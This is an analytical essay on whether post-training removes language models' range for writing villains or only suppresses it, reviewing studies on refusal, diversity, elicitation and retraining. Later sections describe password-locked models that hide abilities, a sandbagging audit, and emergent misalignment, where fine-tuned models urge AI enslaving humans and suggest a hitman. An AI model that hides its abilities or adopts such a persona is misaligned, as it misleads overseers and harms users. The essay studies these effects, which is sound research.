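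The imbalance suggests that the editing itself did some damage, as it probably did when they rewrote whole profiles. Suppose the editing did the same damage in both directions, and immoral goals lower scores as much as moral goals raise them. Then the goals account for (12.11 + 0.33)/2, or about 6.2 points, and the editing for about 5.9. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose scores fell by 14.70 and rose by 1.15, gives 7.9 and 6.8. On these assumptions, immoral goals lower scores by only about half the raw drop.

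Even so, the experiment can't distinguish refusal pressure from lost range. A character often has to hide an immoral goal, so making the goal immoral also makes the scene harder to write. The three versions of the host's conversation would avoid this problem.

### Occasional breaks or constant flatness

Refusals are inconsistent. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, users who repeated a refused request in essentially the same words got past the refusal about 36% of the time. If refusal training affects villain scenes just as inconsistently, a large sample should contain some good scenes and some that falter at a recognizable point, such as the moment before the poison takes effect. A model that has lost the ability to write such scenes should write flat ones every time.

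The averages that Yi and colleagues published don't show this difference, but anyone with the individual scores could plot their spread without generating new scenes. A tester could also mark the turn at which each scene goes wrong. *RoleFUZZER* already tests for one such failure, in which a menacing antagonist becomes a helpful assistant. Using this method to assess the quality of villain scenes is still a proposal.

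The writer's twenty shouting matches would count as flatness, which is some evidence against a pressure that varies erratically from scene to scene. They wouldn't rule out a constant pressure, because a reward that favours softer answers could soften every scene by a similar amount, which would look the same as lost range. General flatness can also have a cause other than pressure against dark content, since post-training narrows fiction of every kind, according to *Narrative Flattening* (2026).

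Breaks in a scene can also mislead the tester, because any long scene may go wrong by chance. The tester needs scenes of equal length about decent characters for comparison. If those break as often, refusal training probably isn't the cause. If only the villains' scenes break, and mostly just before the villains do harm, refusal pressure is a much more likely cause. The good scenes in the sample then show that the model still has the ability.

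### Does quality recover as refusal falls?

To test whether refusal pressure is spoiling the villains, a tester could weaken refusal in several steps. At each step, the tester would measure how much the model still refuses on a separate set of requests and have readers rate new scenes about villains and decent people. If refusal pressure is the cause, the villains should improve as refusals become rarer, while the decent characters stay about the same.

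Jun and colleagues ran part of this test with their decoding method, which strengthens a character's immoral traits without retraining. On Qwen3-8B, the share of immoral characters' lines that a safety classifier flagged rose from 0.30% to 0.69%, while the lines' fidelity to the character profiles more than doubled. So nearly all of the recovered material was harmless, and they conclude that the model had been suppressing safe content. They didn't measure refusal, so we don't know whether the improvement followed a fall in it.

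In human ratings, the improvement was less specific to immoral characters. For a Qwen3 model, the method raised their average rating by 0.56 on a five-point scale, but it also raised the average for moral characters by 0.37. Moral characters, which refusal training does not teach a model to avoid, therefore improved about two thirds as much as immoral ones. For a Mistral model, both groups improved by less than 0.1.

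The full test is still a proposal, and a failure would be hard to interpret. If refusals stopped but the villains stayed flat, the model may have lost the ability to write better ones. But the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found can remain after refusals stop, and it might still be softening the scenes. The intervention could also damage the prose, as some edits that remove refusal seem to do.

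An improvement would be more informative, because if the model wrote better villains without any new training on villains, it must already have had at least that much ability. The intervention might still have helped by changing something else, such as loosening the style, which is why the ratings of decent characters matter. If the intervention closed only half the gap between the model's villains and the base model's, the rest could come from lost range or from a pressure that the intervention didn't affect.

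## Evidence on whether post-training removes range

To show that post-training removed an ability, a tester has to score the model both before and after it. A fall in the villain score isn't enough, because post-training might have weakened the model's fiction in general. The tester also needs to know whether villains lag further behind decent characters than they did in the base model. If *D* is the average score for decent characters and *V* the average for villains, the change in the gap is:

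(*D* − *V*) after post-training − (*D* − *V*) in the base model

The scores below are invented, on a scale like Moral RolePlay's.

| What happened | Base: decent | Base: villains | Finished: decent | Finished: villains | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villains got worse | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 | +0.6 |
| Decent characters improved more | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.6 | +0.5 |
| Villains were always weaker | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0 |
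| All fiction got worse | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 0 |

The finished model's villains score 2.5 or 2.6 in every row, so testing that model alone would tell us almost nothing about which history is true. The change in the gap isn't enough either, because the gap widens nearly as much when both kinds of character improve but decent characters improve more, and in that case the model has lost nothing. A loss specific to villains requires both a wider gap and a lower villain score.

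The OLMo scores that Jun and colleagues published meet both conditions for preference optimization, one step of post-training. The gap in fidelity between moral and immoral scenes widened from 2.44 to 9.66 points, and the score for immoral scenes fell by almost half. A comparison with the base model is still missing.

### Scoring a base model fairly

A base model needs the opening of a story to continue, while an assistant can follow an instruction. If each model gets the prompt that suits it, any difference in the results could come from the prompts, but a shared prompt will probably suit one of them badly.

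Base models are also erratic, which makes averages misleading. Suppose a base model writes 100 scenes with Maeve. Sixty become incoherent and score 1, thirty score 3, and ten are excellent and score 4.5, for an average of 1.95. The finished model writes 100 competent shouting matches that each score about 2.5. The finished model has the better average, but only the base model wrote the subtle Maeve. To judge ability, the tester should therefore also compare how many of each model's scenes pass a fixed standard.

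### Less conflict in continued stories

*Narrative Flattening* compared four saved versions of the open model OLMo 32B: the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The researchers cut off 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, and 330 from a writing workshop and a self-publishing website, at points between 40% and 90% of the way through. Each version wrote five continuations from every cut, and the real ending served as the human comparison.

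A classifier then labelled the main emotion in every sentence. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. For the *New Yorker* stories, the shares of sentences were:

| | Human | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
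| Fear and nervousness | 8.0% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

Post-training removed five sixths of the conflict from the model's continuations. Some of that was an improvement, because the base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors. But the post-trained model wrote much less than they did, so learning to write more like them doesn't explain the whole reduction.

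The study measured conflict rather than villains, and conflict is a poor substitute, so this result is not direct evidence that post-training removes dark characters. The classifier labels the emotion a sentence expresses, not the motive behind it, so the shouting match between Maeve and Erawan would score very high on conflict, while the subtle version, in which Maeve smiles and flatters, would score low. A model that lost the subtle Maeve and kept the shouting one would therefore show more conflict. Fear also rose about fivefold, so the finished model hadn't stopped writing about unpleasant things. No readers rated the stories, so the researchers make no claim about their quality.

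Different prompts also complicate the comparison. The base model received only the story so far, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it in the same style and voice. To test the effect, the researchers added the instruction as plain text before the base model's story. In the *New Yorker* stories, this lowered the base model's combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity from 79.0% to 68.9%. The finished model's share was 20.7%, so the instruction accounts for only a small part of the drop between the two models.

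The result for variety of style was very different. The researchers measured how much the style of the continuations varied from one story to another, with the variance of the human endings set to 1. The base model scored 3.02 without the instruction and 0.70 with it, and the finished model scored 0.37. Adding the instruction, with no change to the weights, therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the apparent narrowing. In the other two collections, the instruction made little difference. A comparison of villains should also test the base model with the same instruction, because the effect of a changed prompt can be mistaken for a lost ability.

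The base model's 46.7% for conflict in *The New Yorker* stories is also a doubtful measure of how much conflict a base model normally writes. Its continuations of those stories averaged about 41 words per sentence, against 16 in the human endings, so some of the text may have been rambling or broken. In its other continuations, even the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity was lower, at 44.6% for the workshop stories and 37.1% for the website stories.

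The later versions all received the same instruction, so the prompt can't explain differences among them. Between fine-tuning and the end of post-training, conflict fell from 10.6% to 7.7%, and surprise and curiosity fell by half. Training caused these drops, but the drop in conflict is far smaller than the headline comparison suggests.

The researchers also compared base and finished versions of three other models. The combined share fell in all three, but not always far below the human figure of 41.0% for *The New Yorker*. In Qwen2.5-32B, for example, it fell from 67.6% to 38.9%.

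### Fewer kinds of story

A model may also lose range by writing the same few stories repeatedly. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task, including story writing.

The clearest measure, the Vendi score, estimates how many different answers a set effectively contains. For sixteen stories, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they are all completely unrelated. If the stories form four equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, the score is 4. The base model's stories averaged 6.9. After full post-training, the figure was about 2.6, whether or not the developers had trained the model to reason before answering.

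An AI judge nevertheless preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning or preference optimization. These models kept almost all of the base model's variety in stories, but won only about half of their comparisons with it. None of the rewards in that training concerned creative writing, so little in it would have improved the stories or made them less varied.

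Some of the lost variety may have been worthless. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers separated the variety lost because the model made fewer mistakes from the variety lost among correct answers. The result depended heavily on the task. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on one test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on one programming test. They couldn't make this division for fiction because stories have no correct answer. For villains, a tester could have readers pick out the good portrayals from each model and then measure variety among those alone.

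The study didn't test villains either, and variety within a set of answers isn't the same as character range. A model that wrote a brilliant, subtle Maeve sixteen times in nearly the same way would score close to 1, while one that wrote sixteen quite different shouting matches would score much higher.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that training causes the collapse in variety and that changes at the time of writing are not enough to fix it. This would matter for elicitation, but their main evidence comes from a single change. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers prefilled an empty reasoning section so that these models answered at once, and checked whether variety returned. The table shows the average difference in meaning between answers, where 0 means all answers have the same meaning.

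| Task | Base | Finished, with reasoning | Finished, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| Summaries of BBC articles | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Switching off reasoning recovered only about 13% of the lost variety in stories, but about 84% in summaries of Reddit posts. The second figure doesn't fit the paper's statement that variety never came back. Some of the recovered variety may be bad summaries, because news summaries got much worse without reasoning.

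The experiment shows that reasoning isn't what makes these models' stories alike, but it doesn't rule out other ways to increase variety while a story is being generated. Adjusting temperature has limits, but Springer and colleagues got more varied stories from assistants by asking for several at once, though these were still less varied than a base model's. None of these methods would restore a character the model could no longer write, and the experiment wasn't designed to test whether such a character exists.

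### Training a model towards one side

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests more directly whether training can damage the ability to take a different point of view on request, using values instead of villains. It uses 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which sets a preference for predictability against comfort with uncertainty. The questions cover six such contrasts, including individual choice against loyalty to a group.

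For each contrast, they trained one copy of a model to favour one side and another to favour the opposite side, which gave twelve copies per model. They did this with supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried preference optimization on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1. They held out about half of the questions from training, including every question about work or family, to test whether the effects spread to new topics.

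The study measured three things at intervals during training. The first was which answer the model chose when the prompt mentioned no values. The second, which the study calls steerability, was whether the model could answer by one side's principle when the prompt described it and told the model to follow it even against its own preference. A question counted as a success only if the model did this for both sides. This steering used only prompts, not changes to activations. The third was whether the model could identify which of the two answers matched a described principle.

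For Llama-3.1, averaged over the twelve copies, the results on unseen questions were:

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After retraining on recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes the answers for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

One-sided training almost eliminated the model's ability to choose the other side's answer when told to. The loss was just as large on questions about work and family, so the model had not merely memorized answers. This is the strongest evidence so far that training on one set of values can do more than change a model's default.

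The experiments on GPT-4.1 mini show that the default can also change without this damage. With preference optimization, nearly all default answers moved to the trained side at every training strength. Recognition and instruction-following both stayed above 80% at the weakest setting but fell below 25% at the strongest. Two models could therefore behave almost identically by default while only one could still take the other side. Likewise, a weak default villain is very little evidence of what a model can do when asked properly.

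The training was much simpler than developers' post-training, which mixes many goals, because every example pushed in one direction. Dierking and colleagues don't present their models as typical of deployed ones. GPT-4.1 mini was also already an assistant before they began, so that experiment shows what extra training does to a finished model, not how the finished model differs from its base. Choosing between two sensible travel plans also takes much less skill than writing a manipulative queen.

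### "Can't" or "won't"

Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to try to explain why the models stopped following instructions. They call the failure a "can't" if a model can't identify which answer the other side would give, and a "won't" if it can identify that answer but still gives the trained one. The two prompts were nearly the same apart from the task, and they stated in the recognition prompt that the question wasn't about the model's own preference.

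When models failed to follow the instructions, they usually also failed to recognize the answers. The paper describes refusal as a small share of the failures without giving a number, but the averages for Llama-3.1 allow an estimate. After training, the model recognized both sides' answers on 11% of questions and followed both instructions on 0.9%. It therefore recognized the answers without following the instructions on between 10.1% and 11% of questions, so roughly one failure in ten counts as a refusal.

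"Refusal" here means that the model chose the trained side, not that it declined to answer. The training didn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so there was no particular reason to expect many refusal failures. Their small share in this experiment therefore doesn't show that refusal pressure plays a small part in bad villain writing.

The other nine tenths were probably not all cases of "can't" either. To pass a question, a model had to identify both sides' answers correctly, so random guessing would pass a quarter of the questions and picking the same answer for both sides would pass none. The trained models scored 11%, which is below the guessing rate, so they were mostly picking the same answer both times. They may no longer have understood the other side, or they may have carried over a habit from training, where they had just spent three rounds choosing one side's answer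 from the same kind of pair. If it was habit, it would explain both failures, and the low score would not show that the models had stopped understanding the other side.

The same paper provides good evidence for this second reading. The researchers removed the two answers and asked the models to respond in their own words from a given point of view. An AI judge rated the responses from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full support for the requested side and 4 was neutral. When Llama-3.1 had to argue against its trained side, its score fell from 6.28 before training to 4.89 after 1,314 training steps. At that point it followed both instructions on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. So Llama-3.1 still leaned towards the opposing side, on average, when it wrote a few sentences, even though it almost never chose the opposing answer.

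A model needs some idea of a position to argue for it, so if the training had erased this knowledge, the written answers should have drifted to neutral or to the trained side. They did become weaker, so the training did some damage in free writing too. But a tester who used only the multiple-choice questions would have greatly overstated that damage.

With reinforcement learning, the multiple-choice results worsened faster when the reward counted for more. The written answers worsened with longer training but, unexpectedly, not with stronger rewards. In free writing, the models trained with the weakest rewards ended up among the worst at following instructions (one scored 4.31), while those trained with the strongest scored 5.38.

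Some models also stopped giving much probability to the letters A and B, the only answers the multiple-choice test accepted. In three of the twelve fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1, that probability fell close to zero, so the test compared two very unlikely answers. This doesn't explain the main result, because instruction-following was no higher than 0.9% in the six copies that still gave the letters at least 80% of the probability.

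Recognition and instruction-following are also less closely linked than the main results suggest. Before training, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of questions but recognized both answers on only 76%, so it must have followed both instructions on at least half of the questions where it failed the recognition test.

The mismatch was larger when Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with American survey questions and trained the model towards the majority view of one political group. Recognition rose from 13% to 33%, while instruction-following fell from 46% to 31%. If poor recognition were the usual cause of failures to follow instructions, instruction-following shouldn't have fallen as recognition rose. A failed recognition test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something.

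### Retraining on recognition questions

Dierking and colleagues then trained the damaged Llama-3.1 copies only on recognition questions, with the correct answers for both sides. Recognition recovered to 94% and instruction-following to 95%, both higher than before any training (last column of the table). The models still chose their trained side by default 90% of the time. In free writing, they followed instructions slightly better than the original model, averaging 6.63 across the two sides compared with 6.28.

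This retraining included no instructions to answer from a particular point of view. The recovery therefore suggests that failing to identify the other side's answer and failing to give it had a common cause. Dierking and colleagues do not claim that the first failure caused the second. They point out that the two kinds of prompt are worded so similarly that practice on one may have helped with the other.

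The habit explanation also fits the recovery. In half of the recognition questions, the correct answer was the one that the earlier training had taught the model to avoid. Retraining thus gave the model the practice it needed to break the habit, by having it choose that answer when a prompt called for it. The model may have been able to predict the other side's choices all along, although retraining can also teach a model something new.

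Some copies recovered less cleanly than others. One went back to choosing its untrained side by default on most questions, and another gave almost no usable written answers at one stage. Seven of the twelve put less than 20% of their probability on the letters A and B, but in the other five, which put at least half there, instruction-following still averaged 95%.

In these experiments, most copies regained the other point of view on request and kept their trained default. This is encouraging for dark fiction because it suggests that a developer might restore a model's ability to write villains without making it behave villainously unprompted. But neither side of a question about travel plans is harmful, so the experiments don't test whether the same holds for a model that learns to write convincing manipulators.

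### Describing without producing

A model can also fail to produce what someone wants even when the request is exact. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether small assistant models could draw random outcomes with stated probabilities. When a coin was supposed to land on heads 0.5% of the time, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

For five of six common types of distribution, the model could correctly state the type and its parameters in at least 90% of cases. This was easy, because the prompts usually listed the probabilities, but it rules out the simplest explanation for the bad samples, that the model misunderstood the request. Larger models without further training did no better at sampling. The best technique that left the weights unchanged removed only 19% of the error. After further training, the small model's probability of heads fell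 to 4.1%, which was much closer to the target but still about eight times too high.

Arabi and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same mismatch in many model families, with some evidence that post-training makes it worse. In Ziaei's survey experiment, GPT-4o could similarly describe how Kenyans' answers would vary, but it gave the same answer every time it role-played one of them.

A coin toss isn't a sensitive subject, so refusal training can't easily explain this failure. That weakens the inference that a model is unwilling to write something because it can recognize it. If a model can explain how Maeve deceives Erawan but writes a shouting match, refusal pressure is one possible cause. Another is that describing a scheme and carrying it out through twenty lines of dialogue are different skills, and the model has only the easier one, as human critics often do.

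### A recognition test for villains

A recognition test could still narrow down the explanations for bad villain writing. Each test pair would contain two passages that continue the same scene and match in length and prose quality. Maeve gets what she wants in both, by charm that hides her purpose in one and by threats in the other. The model reads both passages and answers two separate questions, which passage shows a character who manipulates by charm and which shows one who uses open force. As in the test by Dierking and colleagues, the pair counts as a success only if both answers are right after averaging over the two orders of the passages. The prompt should say that the questions aren't about which character the model likes.

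The model would then write its own scene for each description, and readers who hadn't seen the descriptions would judge which type of character it had portrayed and how well. The combined results would suggest different explanations:

| Recognizes the charming manipulator | Writes one well | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Refusal pressure, weak elicitation, or too little skill as a writer |
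| No | No | The model lost the knowledge or never had it, or a habit distorts its choices |
| No | Yes | The recognition test is faulty |

The tester could check for a habit by adding open questions about the same passages, such as what Maeve wants from Erawan and which of her lines conceals it. A model that always picks the threatening passage but explains the charming one correctly still understands manipulation. The free-writing results for Llama-3.1 suggest that this check could change the conclusion.

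A second set of pairs should involve harmless tact. For example, one friend might gently hint another away from a bad haircut, while a blunter friend says it looks awful. These scenes also depend on the difference between what a character says and what she means. A model that fails on both sets probably has trouble with hidden meaning in general, but if it fails only on the manipulators, the trouble is related to the dark content.

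Testers can't call the result a loss until they have run the same test on the base model. They could prompt it with a few solved examples in plain text, followed by a new pair, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two answers. They should test the finished model in both this format and its usual one to see how much the format matters.

Suppose the base model passes on both the tact scenes and the manipulation scenes. If the finished model still passes on tact but fails on manipulation, even in the open questions, post-training has probably damaged its knowledge of manipulative characters. If the finished model passes everything, it has kept that knowledge and probably doesn't need exemplars that explain what a subtle villain looks like. It might still have lost the skill of writing one, which no recognition test can measure.

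## Whether retraining restores an ability or teaches it

A tester can look for the missing skill by fine-tuning the finished model, which means training it further, on well-written villain scenes. The tester has to find a good prompt by guesswork, but fine-tuning software calculates how to adjust the weights so that each word of an example scene becomes more likely. Fine-tuning can therefore overcome a habit of shouting, or a pull towards refusal, that no known prompt gets around. *The Elicitation Game* tested several methods on abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden. Fine-tuning worked best, exemplars and prefills did moderately well, and steering was ineffective.

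However, success after retraining doesn't show whether the model already had the ability. If a model writes a subtle Maeve after training on 5,000 scenes about subtle manipulators, it may have learned how from those scenes. The recognition retraining by Dierking and colleagues left the same doubt.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, base the distinction on what a model can already produce in practice, with limited samples and computation. Training is elicitation if it makes such outputs more common, and creation if it brings new outputs within reach. Neither a better score nor the type of training shows which has happened. Supervised fine-tuning on excellent examples can teach behaviour that the model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only make a rare behaviour common.

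The second case can look dramatic. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. For two possible outputs *a* and *b*, the best solution under that penalty satisfies:

log(new odds of *a* against *b*) = log(old odds) + (reward for *a* − reward for *b*)/β

Suppose a sly Maeve scene is 1,000 times less likely than a shouting match, so the logarithm of the old odds is −6.9. If β is 0.1 and the sly scene's reward is one point higher, the new logarithm is −6.9 + 10 = 3.1, which makes the sly scene about 22 times as likely as the shouting match. The model now nearly always writes the sly scene, which it almost never wrote before, without any new examples. But training can't reward the sly scene if it never appears during training.

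### Measuring how much the examples supplied

Before retraining, a model with a latent ability to write dark fiction and a model without that ability can both produce the same shouting match when asked for it. The model without the ability should need to learn more from the training examples before it improves. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this difference.

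The measure comes from data compression. If a model gives a word a probability of one half, encoding that word takes one bit. At a probability of about one in a thousand, it takes ten. A model that predicts a scene well can therefore encode it in fewer bits. During training, the tester records how many bits each scene costs just before the model trains on it. The excess description length, or EDL, is:

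EDL = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) − *n* × L_final

Here Lᵢ is the model's loss on scene *i* when it first sees it, and L_final is its average loss on unseen scenes after training. The difference is the information the model took from the training scenes that it could use on new ones. If the training data are random, the model can memorize them, but its loss on new data doesn't fall, so the EDL stays near zero.

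In an invented example, two models each need 1,300 bits to encode a typical scene about a manipulator. The first has a latent ability to write such scenes, and after training on 10 of them it needs 1,000 bits. The second lacks the ability and takes 2,000 training scenes to reach the same figure. Real models would improve more gradually.

| | Latent ability | Absent ability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new scene before training | 1,300 bits | 1,300 bits |
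| Cost after 20 training scenes | 1,000 bits | 1,300 bits |
| Cost after 5,000 training scenes | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| EDL after 20 scenes | 3,000 bits (150 per scene) | 0 |
| EDL after 5,000 scenes | 3,000 bits (0.6 per scene) | 600,000 bits (120 per scene) |

Both models show the same improvement after 5,000 scenes, but the difference between them is obvious after 20. They also differ in EDL per scene, which falls throughout when the ability is latent but rises at first when the model has to learn something new. In this example, the second model's EDL per scene peaks at 300 bits after 2,000 scenes, then declines as further scenes add nothing. A tester therefore needs measurements from small training sets as well as large ones.

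Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to explain the two patterns. Suppose a model can interpret a request for a villain in eight ways and can already write each one well. A single training scene that fits only one interpretation is enough to identify the intended one, which removes three bits of uncertainty. A model that has to learn to write manipulation from scratch may need to see many techniques. If there are 50, and each training scene shows one at random, the model needs about 225 scenes on average to see them all.

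Experiments support the distinction between restoring an ability and teaching it. *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) tested it on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, made a task that had needed teaching behave like elicitation and cut the information required by a factor of 10 to 100. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half the gain from full fine-tuning.

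EDL is harder to apply to fiction because it measures how well a model predicts text, not how well the model writes. Donoway and colleagues also warn that models learn the format of an answer quickly, and that this early gain can obscure how they learn the task itself. They recommend scoring only the answer where possible, but a villain scene has no separate answer. A model could quickly pick up a novelist's short sentences and punctuation, and predict the scenes better, without learning anything about manipulation. A tester could instead score only the lines in which a character hides a purpose.

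An ability can also be partly latent. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match medical terms with their identifiers. Among the pairs the model already partly knew, it learned the better-known ones faster, in about 4 to 8 passes through the data. A finished model might similarly know how flatterers talk and why people fall for them, yet be unable to combine the two in a scene. It would probably learn to do so from a few dozen examples. Quick learning is therefore good evidence that much of the ability survived, but not that all of it did.

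### Hiding an ability on purpose

Speed of learning is easier to interpret if we know how quickly models recover abilities they definitely have. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid known abilities by training models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the coding test, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to copy the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned each locked model without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned.

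On tasks with long answers (writing code, solving mathematics problems and explaining errors in code), a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Villain scenes are long, so they may be closer to the first group, though they have no correct answer to check.

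The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, supplied them, the locked model outperformed it but often stayed well below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw. When explaining errors in code, the locked model fell short even when trained on good reference answers, probably because it couldn't imitate them well. It always came close to full performance when trained on answers from the strong model it had learned to copy. This is a reason not to rely only on famous novelists for training scenes. The base model's best scenes might work better, because they are closer to what the finished model could write.

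Training on one kind of locked problem usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password, but training on a subject that had never been locked wasn't very effective at unlocking them. A model that has the ability to write good villains might therefore still write them badly after training on well-written scenes about decent people.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training without demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers, trained on the best 64 and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors, provided that the locked model's visible answers were good enough at the start. It did worse in mathematics when too few of the starting answers were worth rewarding. The method would suit dark fiction because the model being tested writes every scene, so only the judge's choices add information. If the model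 progressed from shouting matches to subtle scenes within a few rounds, the training probably restored the ability rather than taught it.

Quick success after fine-tuning would count against the claim that the ability is absent from the weights, but it wouldn't show that any prompt could have brought it out. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out without supplying it. For translation, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but couldn't include a dictionary. A locked model meets this definition because the password works. Nobody knows of a password for Maeve, and there may not be one.

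Natural cases may also be harder to unlock. A password lock is a simple rule added to a model that has often just practised the hidden skill, so the skill may be unusually easy to recover. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained tiny models that were locked from the start, and these needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. A finished model that needs 80 scenes where a locked one needs 20 may therefore still have the ability.

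### What fine-tuning does for prose and variety

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) provides the best evidence that fine-tuning can improve literary writing. In the study, 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, imitated 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. Three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, worked from the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of what should happen. In blind comparisons, expert judges preferred the human excerpt 82.7% of the time.

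The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage to be imitated. This time the experts preferred the AI's excerpt 62% of the time. A tester who gave up after 20 exemplars would have badly underestimated what training could achieve. Part of the change may have come from using one model instead of three and only 30 of the 50 authors in the second comparison.

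The result doesn't show that the ability was latent, because the model could have learned an author's style from the training data, which on average contained 583 times as many tokens as the prompts. The comparison was between prompting and training on everything an author had written, so it doesn't show whether 20 passages would have done nearly as well.

The study also provides little evidence about villains. One of the authors was Ottessa Moshfegh, and the instructions described her characters as amoral and perverse in their motivations, so some of the excerpts probably count as dark fiction. But the percentages cover all the authors together. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also acknowledge that short excerpts may not reflect plot or character development. The summaries supplied the plot, so a model could write beautiful sentences in this test without working out how a character like Maeve should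 deceive anyone.

Fine-tuning can also restore variety. Skobelev and colleagues trained four small assistant models on people's answers to three large surveys and on their solutions to programming problems. They divided how often two of a model's answers matched by how often two human answers matched. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people have. On the surveys, three of the models began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough training data all four came close to 1. On the programming problems, some models began with too much variety and others with too little, and both groups moved towards the human level.

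Retraining can make a repetitive model's output varied again, but this is no evidence that the variety was latent. In another experiment, Skobelev and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages. Some started from random weights and had nothing to recover, yet their variety also approached the right level as the training data grew. The researchers also proved that the difference between how often two of the model's answers match and how often two of the target's do can't exceed the square root of a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions. A model that gets close enough to its training data must therefore have about the right variety, wherever it started. If a model trained on 5,000 villain scenes writes many different villains, this mostly shows that the training worked.

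### A malicious persona from insecure code

The evidence is stronger when a model shows dark behaviour that its training examples did not contain. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they call emergent misalignment, which they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained unexplained security flaws. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

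Training on flawed code can't teach a model to talk about enslaving people. A model that does so after this training must already have had the material for those answers, and the training made it more likely to use it. This is good evidence that some kind of dark persona survives post-training.

Research on the models' activations supports the same conclusion. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found internal features that correspond to misaligned characters. Strengthening one of them, a "toxic persona", made a model more misaligned, and weakening it had the opposite effect. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open models and found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Steering individual features produced misalignment rates of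 up to 62% in models without that fine-tuning. They searched a million documents from a pretraining collection for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination, so the persona seems to come partly from fiction.

A character who announces that humans should be enslaved has more in common with the shouting match than with Maeve, a queen who hides her aims. Betley and colleagues asked eight short questions, and an AI judge scored the answers for harm and coherence. A wooden villain could score high on both. They also found that the fine-tuned models were more willing to deceive, but that takes less skill than Maeve's flattery. The training also changed how the Assistant answers by default, while a novelist needs an Assistant that writes a villain on request and otherwise behaves well.

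To test whether post-training creates this persona by teaching the model what to avoid, Betley and colleagues repeated the experiment on a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and found the same effect. The base model gave misaligned answers even more often than its post-trained version. That would fit the idea that post-training partly suppresses the persona, but they advise caution about the exact rates, because malicious answers were hard to distinguish from insecure code in this test.

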